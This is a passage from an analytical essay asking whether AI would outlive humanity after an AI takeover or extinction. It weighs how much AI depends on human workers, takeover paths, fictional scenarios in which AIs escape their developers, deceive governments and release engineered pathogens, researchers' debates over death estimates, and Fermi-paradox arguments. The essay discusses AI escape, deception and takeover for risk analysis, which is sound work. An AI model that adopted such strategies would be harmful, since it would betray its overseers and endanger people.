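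Cotra would most like to see a map of the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, showing which jobs people do and which machines do. It would show, for example, how automated TSMC's factories are and how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. If her forecast is right, the number of people that AI depends on should fall noticeably over the next few years. She admits that counting them would be difficult near the end, when there may be robots everywhere and a few people still doing odd jobs, and it may not be clear whether machines could replace them.

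## What could happen after an AI takeover

An AI might take over well before machines could replace human workers. It would then still need the people it controlled. The outcome would depend largely on whether it replaced its workers with machines before it harmed them, and whether it kept running afterward.

The table sets out five paths. On the last one, people use AI as a weapon, and no AI has to take control.

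| Path | What it requires | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| AIs rule and keep human workers | Control over people before machines can replace them | People and AIs |
| AIs replace their workers, then kill or spare them | Control that lasts until machines can do all the essential work | AIs, and people if the AIs spare them |
| Everyone dies too early | A way of killing everyone that works before the AIs stop, or carries on without them | Neither |
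| AIs rule and later fail | AIs that spare people, then break down for good | People who had come to depend on AIs |
| People use AI to cause extinction | A weapon that kills everyone, used before machines can run an economy alone | Neither |

### Rule by AI, work by people

Forethought, a research group, expects people to work under AI direction even without a takeover. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* explains that AI could direct manual workers so that they become about as productive as today's best, or more so. This requires better AI but not better machinery, so it will probably come before fully automatic factories. Once people are working as efficiently as they can, demand for physical labour could drive the development of robots. Forethought thinks the incentives will be huge, since cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and make new weapons possible. An AI that had already taken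 over would have a further incentive, because human workers can strike or rebel.

AIs may also depend on some workers only because of a rule, and that dependence would end once the AIs could ignore it. In one story by Critch and Tsimerman, a social taboo bars general-purpose AIs from affecting anyone who hasn't agreed to it, so AI-run companies hire staff to carry out instructions that robots could follow just as well. Lee's mine workers and cable layers, by contrast, would still be essential after a takeover.

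An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep alive only as many people as the work required. Suppose that AI production needs 20 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and that each relies on three other people, such as farmers, doctors and children. The AI would have a reason to keep 80 million people alive, about 1% of humanity. It might still leave the others alone, because workers would be less willing to work if it killed their relatives and neighbours. If Lee is right that AI may never become self-sufficient, the AI could need human workers for as long as it kept control.

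### Two stories about securing supplies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast with two endings. In the ending where developers don't slow down, America and China each have a superintelligent AI by 2028, and each AI persuades its government that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where an AI plans production. Workers come for the high pay and take instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

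In 2029 the two AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. People realise that they are obsolete, and most live on a generous public income. Consensus-1 keeps waiting because it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and grows stronger every month. By mid-2030 it has not needed human labour for some time, and people have become an obstacle to its factories, so it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

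The story's robot build-up looks too fast, at least on those dates. Counterpoint expects companies to ship somewhat more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If the robots were all humanoids, output would have to double about every three months to reach a million a month by the end of 2028. A slower build-up would not change the order of events, but the AI would need people for longer.

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different order. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and secretly runs copies of itself around the world. Sable still depends on human infrastructure, but it treats competing AI projects as a threat, and some of them are in military laboratories it can't reach. So it designs a virus that causes a mild illness and then, about a month later, 12 types of cancer. A public version of Sable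 supplies personalised cures, which lets Sable choose whom to save.

Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity is dead, and every GPU in the world is running Sable's public version to find cures. The shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. As the cancers return, factories build androids to replace the dead. About three years after leaving its developer's laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself and develops molecular machines that can build what it needs from common elements in the air, and the remaining humans die only after that.

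Both AIs secure their supplies before they cause extinction, but Consensus-1 harms nobody until robots have replaced human labour, whereas Sable harms people to get the robots built. Much of this difference is due to rivals. Consensus-1 loses little by waiting, while Sable might lose everything, like an AI with a high risk of being stopped in the strike-or-wait model. Sable therefore kills some people while keeping the economy going, an option that model leaves out.

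Sable's plan is riskier than it looks. Suppose the supply chain contains 1,000 teams of three people, and each team shares knowledge that nobody else has. If the disease kills 10% of people at random, it will wipe out about one whole team on average. To prevent this, Sable would have to know which people mattered and cure them in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, that many paths lead to the same end and any one detailed path is unlikely, so they don't offer the story as a forecast. They say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow version readers could follow. In a quicker version, the developer tells Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story skips from its opening to superintelligence. Sable would then spend almost no time dependent on people.

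An AI could build its robots before it controlled the whole world. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a plan in which an AI takes over one country, builds the robots there, and then releases biological weapons. That country would need to have, or be able to import, everything the robots and chips depended on.

### Whether an AI would kill people it didn't need

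Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy, and an AI would harvest it as long as it got more out than it put in. If it ignored living things but enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks that getting rid of them would be easier than policing them forever.

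He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are alive because some people like horses. Trading with an AI might not keep people alive, because a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that he would put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%, not 99%. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's growth by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on causes such as protecting the environment and honouring gods they doubt exist. If the gain from killing people is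 that small, even a very slight wish to keep them alive would outweigh it.

Christiano thought three other motives for killing people were more likely than indifference. AIs at war with one another might have to grow at full speed or seize what people need. A weak AI might kill many people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to make itself safe. Or an AI might want something that people's survival would prevent, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

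An AI at war with a rival would lose much more by sparing people. Suppose that an AI without rivals would lose a billionth of everything it will ever own by waiting a month. An AI in a race with an equal might lose a tenth, because its rival would take territory in the meantime. It would then wait for people only if it valued their survival at a tenth or more of everything else it wanted.

Soares answered that he had meant to discuss only indifferent AIs. He believes that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He also doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, since one would probably win quickly. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a little like humans, but expects it to replace humanity with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us.

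He and Christiano therefore disagree much less about what an indifferent AI would do than about whether a trained AI would be indifferent. The answer also affects whether AI would outlast the people it kills, because an AI that dismantles the Earth for materials already has an enormous industry, while a weak AI that kills people because it considers them a threat may not.

### Estimates of how many would die

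Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, gave estimates for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), while warning that the notes were low-effort and the topic very speculative. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, he expected about half of the people alive to die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counted extinction only if the takeover caused it within 300 years.

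| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes the Earth unliveable | 25% | 15% |
| Killing helps the AIs take or keep power | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| AIs want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly his 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to around half.

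His figures for industry depend on the AIs wanting, at least slightly, to keep people alive. He put the chance of this at 85%, either because the AIs cared or because someone, such as aliens they met later, might reward them for it. He thought there was a 20% chance that a slight wish wouldn't be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight wish exists and saves most people (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, the same calculation gives 10%.

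Another reader objected in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of an AI's future resources might be a galaxy, and an AI that preferred the galaxy to the human race would take the galaxy.

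Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up the billionth, however much that turned out to be. He argued that people often care in this way, and that most wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The human example shows that such caring is possible, but it is weak evidence about minds that develop through a very different process. Greenblatt became a little less optimistic during the discussion and raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to 35%. A participant in the earlier discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* lowered their estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to 20%.

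How much an AI would lose by sparing us also depends on its patience, as Greenblatt noted. If an AI values each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay to spare us would lose it about 0.08% of the value it hopes for. That is more than 800,000 times the loss to a perfectly patient AI, which would be one billionth. The most patient AIs, which have the strongest reason to wait until they can outlast us, could therefore also spare us with the least loss, if they cared at all.

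Deaths during the takeover itself are harder to estimate. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Readers answered that coup leaders need people to govern and countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. That is true of an AI with its own robots, but an AI without them would have much the same reasons for restraint as a human coup leader. Greenblatt added that the killing in *AI 2027* hardly improved the AI's prospects, since it had already won. Killing people earlier would have risked a stronger response.

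### When the machines stop

An AI might kill people before it could survive without them because it feared a rival, overrated its own skills or didn't care about its own survival. Greenblatt thinks a large number of rogue AIs would make mass deaths more likely, because at least one of them might gain from starting a pandemic. But Cotra says self-sufficiency seems necessary for AIs to cause full extinction. An AI without it, and without a weapon like the greenhouse gases RAND describes, would probably stop running while some people were still alive.

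People might also outlive an AI that had ruled them for years. Their prospects would depend on how many practical skills they had lost. If careers last 40 years and nobody trains after the AI takes over skilled work, about three-quarters of the trained workers will still be of working age after ten years, and none after forty. In *AI 2027*, if Consensus-1 had stopped working in late 2029, many of the survivors would have been former engineers and farmers. If it had stopped two generations later, their grandchildren might have had to learn both trades from books while food was running out.

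To outlive the AI, the survivors would also need either a habitable Earth or shelters they could run themselves. Greenblatt observes that an AI that only slightly wanted to keep people alive might put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Their air and food would then depend on its machines, and if the AI later failed, they would all die unless they had learned to run the shelters. Leaving the Earth habitable would use more of the AI's resources than building shelters, though Greenblatt estimates that it would still use less than a billionth of them.

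If people used AI to cause extinction, what remained would depend on how far automation had advanced. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with its government releases lethal pathogens, keeping a vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die. Robotics companies in the story already have machines that mine materials and build more machines, so these machines might keep running after the last person had died. If the same attack had happened ten years earlier, nobody would have been left to repair the machines.

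Nobody needs to intend the deaths either. In another of their stories, robots gradually take over the economy and gain legal rights. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have too little money or political power to stop it, and most starve. Although no AI planned for a world without people, the machines are already self-sufficient by then and are likely to outlast everyone.

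### A tree with invented numbers

Some invented numbers show how these paths combine. Suppose that patient AIs, meaning AIs that care about lasting and are prepared to wait, cause 70% of all the extinctions in which AI is involved. Impatient AIs, accidents and human attackers cause the other 30%. Suppose also that AI is self-sufficient when the last person dies in 95% of the extinctions that patient AIs cause, but in only 20% of the rest. The chance that AI survives the event is then

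0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725.

If 80% of the AIs that outlive humanity persist in the long run, the chance that an extinction leaves a lasting AI is 0.725 × 0.8 = 0.58. In another 14.5% of extinctions, AI outlives humanity but fails later. In the remaining 27.5%, AI stops operating at about the time people die out.

The next table changes one number at a time:

| Change | AI survives the event | AI lasts |
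|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 58% |
| Patient AIs cause only 30% of extinctions | 42.5% | 34% |
| Patient AIs are self-sufficient in only 50% of their cases | 41% | 33% |
| AI is self-sufficient in 80% of the other cases | 90.5% | 72% |
| Only 20% of surviving AIs last | 72.5% | 14.5% |

The 50% figure could hold if fear of rivals pushed patient AIs to attack before they were ready. The 80% figure might be right if most extinctions happened late, when machines already ran the economy.

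A figure as high as 95% could be right even if AI might depend on people for most of the period in which it could kill them. AIs that care about lasting tend to wait, and this selection effect means that most of the extinctions they cause come after they can manage without people. Suppose AI could kill everyone from 2030 but becomes self-sufficient only at the start of 2039. An AI that attacked in a random year from 2030 to 2039 would have a 10% chance of being self-sufficient. A patient AI that nobody stopped would wait until 2039 and would certainly be self-sufficient.

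Waiting also reduces the number of extinctions that patient AIs cause. If there are 100 patient AIs and 100 impatient ones, people or rivals might stop 60 of the patient AIs while they wait, and another 10 might decide to spare humanity, leaving 30 that cause extinction. If 50 of the impatient AIs kill everyone, patient AIs cause 30 of the 80 extinctions, or about 38%. With the other numbers unchanged, AI survives the extinction 48% of the time.

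But if most impatient AIs lose power too soon and only 10 of the 100 cause extinction, patient AIs account for 30 of 40 extinctions, or 75%, and AI survives 76% of the time. That figure may be too low, because the impatient AIs that succeed are more likely than the others to have machines that can run without people.

Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of the 24 percentage points of extinction risk in Greenblatt's table, and an industry that can kill everyone by growing could probably operate without humans. By this rough estimate, AI would survive at least the first years after about 60% of extinctions. Greenblatt considered only successful takeovers, so his estimates leave out human attackers and AIs that destroyed themselves before they had won.

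## What changes if no AI outlives humanity

Matthew Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that human extinction caused by AI would not obviously destroy nearly all the value the future could hold. An asteroid that killed everyone would do so, because nobody would be left to carry on civilisation, but AIs could go on to build a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies. Barnett was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think that even a slight cut in the risk of extinction is worth years of delay to AI, because they believe extinction would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

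One reply is that humanity could go extinct before AIs can sustain themselves, for example if somebody released an engineered pathogen next year. The contrast between AI-caused extinction and extinction by asteroid would then largely disappear.

### Whether the successors would count

Impartial utilitarians judge an outcome by how much well-being it contains, whether humans or AIs have it. For them, the difference between replacement and joint extinction depends on what the AIs' lives would be like. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in Scientific American, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio call a future of machines bleak if the machines are "zombies" that act intelligently but experience nothing, but think we should welcome it if the machines are conscious.

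Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units. The table shows how much of that value extinction would destroy, depending on what an AI civilisation would be worth. The last column uses the invented figure from earlier that 58% of extinctions leave a lasting AI, and treats AIs that don't last as worth nothing.

| Worth of a lasting AI civilisation | Loss if AIs replace us | Loss if AI dies out too | Average loss |
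|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (as good as ours) | 0 | 100 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 71 |
| 0 (no experiences) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −50 (more suffering than happiness) | 150 | 100 | 129 |

In the first row, Barnett's argument removes more than half of the expected loss. But if the future could contain trillions of lives, the remaining 42% is still far larger than the loss from a few years' delay. So a utilitarian who valued AIs as much as people would still have a strong reason to delay AI if the delay made joint extinction less likely. In the bottom row, joint extinction is the better of the two outcomes because it prevents the suffering.

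Barnett accepts that a utilitarian case for delay could rest on the claim that AIs won't be conscious, or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering. But he objects that people who favour delay rarely argue for either claim, and he suspects that many simply prefer their own species. He thinks we should suspend judgement because an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours.

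Readers replied that the uncertainty isn't so evenly balanced, because people share genes and culture, and so most of their values, with the next generation, whereas an AI would probably care about other things. Barnett answered that developers will shape AIs with human data, and that a world can be worse by human standards without containing less well-being.

Both sides were discussing future AIs in general, but if an AI had killed eight billion people, that would be evidence that it gave little weight to anyone else's welfare. Such an AI would be less likely to fill the universe with other happy beings, though its own life might still go well. If the pi machine enjoyed computing digits, a utilitarian would have to count its enjoyment, even if the activity seems pointless to us.

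Other moral views give less weight to the AIs' experiences. One reader valued the continuation of human civilisation over that of an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that we have inherited obligations to past and future generations, and have no right to trade away our descendants' influence. On either view, replacement by AIs might be a slightly smaller loss than joint extinction, but both would end humanity's future.

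People who care chiefly about those now alive have no reason to distinguish between extinction that AI survives and extinction that it doesn't, since everyone dies either way. Barnett puts most weight on living people and calls extinction a moral disaster for those it kills. He doesn't mention what AI does after extinction when he argues against delay on their behalf. He supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and that AI could otherwise have prevented the 68 million deaths expected each year. The pause would then remove a 1% risk to everyone, but 680 million people, about 8.3% of the population, would die whom AI could have saved.

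The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Barnett had borrowed an old estimate from a reader, who said that 2% was a lower bound and expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. If the pause reduced the risk by ten points over the decade, it would save about 820 million lives on average and would be worth it. Both totals would be the same whether or not the AIs outlived the people they killed.

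### The rest of life on Earth

Other species would usually do better if AI died out with us, because a lasting AI might take their sunlight or dismantle the planet. One writer who expects AI to do this put the chance that nature would survive an AI that had killed all humans below 0.1%. A critic put it at around 1%, partly because conservation is a fairly simple goal that a misaligned AI might have learned from people, and partly because one planet would be a tiny share of its resources.

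Both estimates assume a superintelligence that keeps running. If the AI stopped within weeks, other species would only have to survive whatever killed us. A disease that infected only humans would leave forests and oceans largely intact. But greenhouse gases, which of the methods RAND considered are the most likely to end both humans and AI, would also make the planet too hot for a great many other animals. An AI that failed after a century or more of industrial growth could already have done most of its damage.

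Whether other animals survive also affects how final joint extinction would be. Barnett's asteroid rules out any later civilisation, but a pathogen might spare animals from which another intelligent species could evolve. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. The paper also uses a model in which intelligent life must pass through several "hard steps", evolutionary changes that would typically take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime.

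Suppose each hard step takes 10 billion years on average. The chance of repeating one step within 1.1 billion years would be about 10%, and the chance of repeating three would be about one in 5,000. A disaster that spared apes and crows would therefore leave a far better chance of intelligent life evolving again than one that spared only microbes. A lasting AI would probably use up the planet long before evolution could repeat the missing steps.

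### Garrett's proposal

If other civilisations have built AI, their fate might tell us what to expect, but astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this lack of evidence and the huge number of places where life could have begun. One possible explanation is a Great Filter, a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space.

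The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI is the barrier. AI advances faster than space travel, so he expects most civilisations to build a superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy them.

He tested the idea with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending radio signals. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, and then by *L*, the number of years for which a civilisation keeps transmitting. With optimistic values for everything else, Garrett gets

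*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*.

If AI ends civilisations after they have used radio for 100 to 200 years, only one or two would be transmitting at any time, and we would be unlikely to detect them.

Garrett describes two ways AI might destroy the civilisation that made it. Rival groups could hand weapons to AI systems that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, which he wrote in The Conversation could destroy the AI systems too. Or a superintelligence could release a virus to get rid of its makers. But he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers to exist, and he says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space.

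The second route therefore explains much less than the first. If the AI survives and uses radio, the civilisation's transmitting lifetime continues. If such AIs lasted a million years, the same formula would give 10,000 of them in the galaxy. Garrett's low figure holds only if the AIs die or stop transmitting.

### The objection from expansion

A surviving AI could also spread through the galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly half a day's output from a large power station. At that speed a probe would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, around a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If probes could build more probes on arrival, one launch might be enough to reach the whole galaxy.

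In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Walton concludes that only a strange kind of AI could be the filter that stops civilizations from spreading through the galaxy. It would have to be aggressive enough to kill its makers, but then either have no interest in expanding or destroy itself before it spread. Walton finds it simpler to suppose that intelligent life is so rare that nobody in our galaxy has reached this point before.

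Rees and Livio argue that machines would not evolve by natural selection, so they might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. Walton replies that any AI that spread would be subject to selection, because its distant copies could not stay synchronized when messages between them took thousands of years. But Walton's argument applies only after an AI has started to spread, which Rees and Livio's machines might never do.

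*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that many AIs might become powerful while still unstable, with goals that contradict themselves or change whenever the AI examines them. Such an AI could destroy its makers and itself. An AI with stable goals might fail for other reasons, but probably after it had had time to launch something into space. A reader objected that an unstable AI might release simple self-copying probes before it crashed, which would carry on without it.

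For an AI filter to explain the galaxy's silence, nearly every AI would have to fail before launching a successful probe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the paradox would hardly be any weaker. If our galaxy had produced 100,000 AIs, each would need less than about a one in 144,000 chance of launching a successful probe for there to be an even chance that none had. With ten AIs, a chance of about one in 15 would be low enough. An AI filter is therefore most plausible if civilisations are already rare, but in that case the silence needs less explanation.

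Joint extinction would also have to happen early to explain the silence. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites arguments that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after self-copying probes exist. An AI that can make such probes is already close to self-sufficient. AIs would therefore have to become able to kill their makers well before they could live without them, and would have to kill them in that interval almost every time.

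### Other reasons for the silence

Civilisations may be very rare. Sandberg and his co-authors use a simplified example to show how easily this could be true. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine numbers, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every number takes the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But if we draw each number at random from its range, the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time, because a few very low numbers are enough to make intelligent life rare. They conclude that the lack of any sign of other civilisations gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival.

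AIs might also be common but spread too fast for us to see them coming. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Suppose one began a billion light-years away and spread at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light would reach us only about 110 million years before the civilisation arrived. At 10% of the speed of light, we would have nine billion years to notice it. The 40% to 50% estimate assumes that our own date is typical of when such civilisations begin, which nobody can check, but the calculation of warning times doesn't depend on that assumption.

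Or they might spread inconspicuously. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes hypothetical AIs that are almost everywhere but too thinly spread to leave a detectable footprint. Ivliev also expects quiet expansion, by small probes rather than machines that enclose whole stars. He nevertheless treats the absence of probes near the Sun as evidence that no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever reached that stage. That inference seems too strong, since astronomers could easily miss a dormant 10-kilogram probe in the Solar System.

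Searches have ruled out some of the more conspicuous possibilities. Machines that captured a large share of a galaxy's starlight would have to re-emit the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the light from 129 nearby galaxies and found none that needed such machines to explain it. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain machines that capture a quarter of the starlight. In quiet galaxies without a bright central black hole, they could typically rule out machines capturing as little as 0.3%. An AI that had enclosed a million average stars in a galaxy of 100 billion would capture only 0.001%, far below that limit.

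Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that falling birth rates end civilisations, and that their machines never become conscious and stop working once nobody needs them. He argues that we would otherwise see machines colonising the universe. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, and if civilisations were rare, that would also explain why we see no such machines.

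The silence should change our minds only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that AIs always die with their makers and that they usually last. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that civilisations are too rare for us to see any, whatever their AIs do. If AIs always die with their makers, we would see nothing even if civilisations were common, so the chance of a silent sky is 100%. If AIs usually last and civilisations are common, there is still a 20% chance that we would see nothing, because the AIs might be quiet or fast, so the overall chance of a silent sky is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%. Observing silence therefore raises the probability that AIs always die with their makers from 50% to about 60%.

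Even that increase depends on leaving out AIs that outlive their makers but never leave their home planet. They would produce the same silence as joint extinction, so we can't tell from an empty sky which of the two is more likely.
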